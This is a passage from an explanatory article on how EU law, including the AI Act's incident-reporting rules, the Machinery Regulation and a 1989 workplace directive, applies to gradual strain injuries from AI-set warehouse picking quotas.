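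One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, had worked at JFK8 for about six years when pain began in his right hand, which kept hitting a metal shelf as he grabbed items. He later woke up unable to open the hand and was out of work for nearly a year and a half. Under the law, an ergonomist should now be examining jobs like his before they cause such an injury.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a *serious incident* to the national authorities. High-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so AI that tracks a picker's rate would probably count as high-risk. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, including death and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

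This definition can cover some gradual harm, because it includes indirect effects and doesn't require the harm to be sudden. A faulty controller that overheated a pipe for two years could qualify if the pipe then burst. Strain injuries from software that works as intended are much less certain to qualify, since nothing has malfunctioned and perhaps nothing has happened that a court would call an incident. A provider must report once it has established that the AI system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. Establishing that link may take years for strain injuries.

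Another duty fits slow harm better because it applies even without an incident. If an employer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger health or safety, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so those for worker monitoring apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from August 2, 2028.

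The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, covers gradual strain more clearly. Manufacturers must design machines to cause operators as little fatigue and physical stress as possible, and must consider principles that include avoiding a work rate set by the machine. The directive it replaces has had a similar requirement since the end of 2009. But a manufacturer can comply and still sell the machine to a warehouse that then sets a punishing quota.

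A 1989 directive on health and safety at work requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with particular attention to monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. The directive sets no maximum rate, so an inspector who thinks a picker's quota is too high would still need an estimate like Elderwand's 1,940 items a shift.
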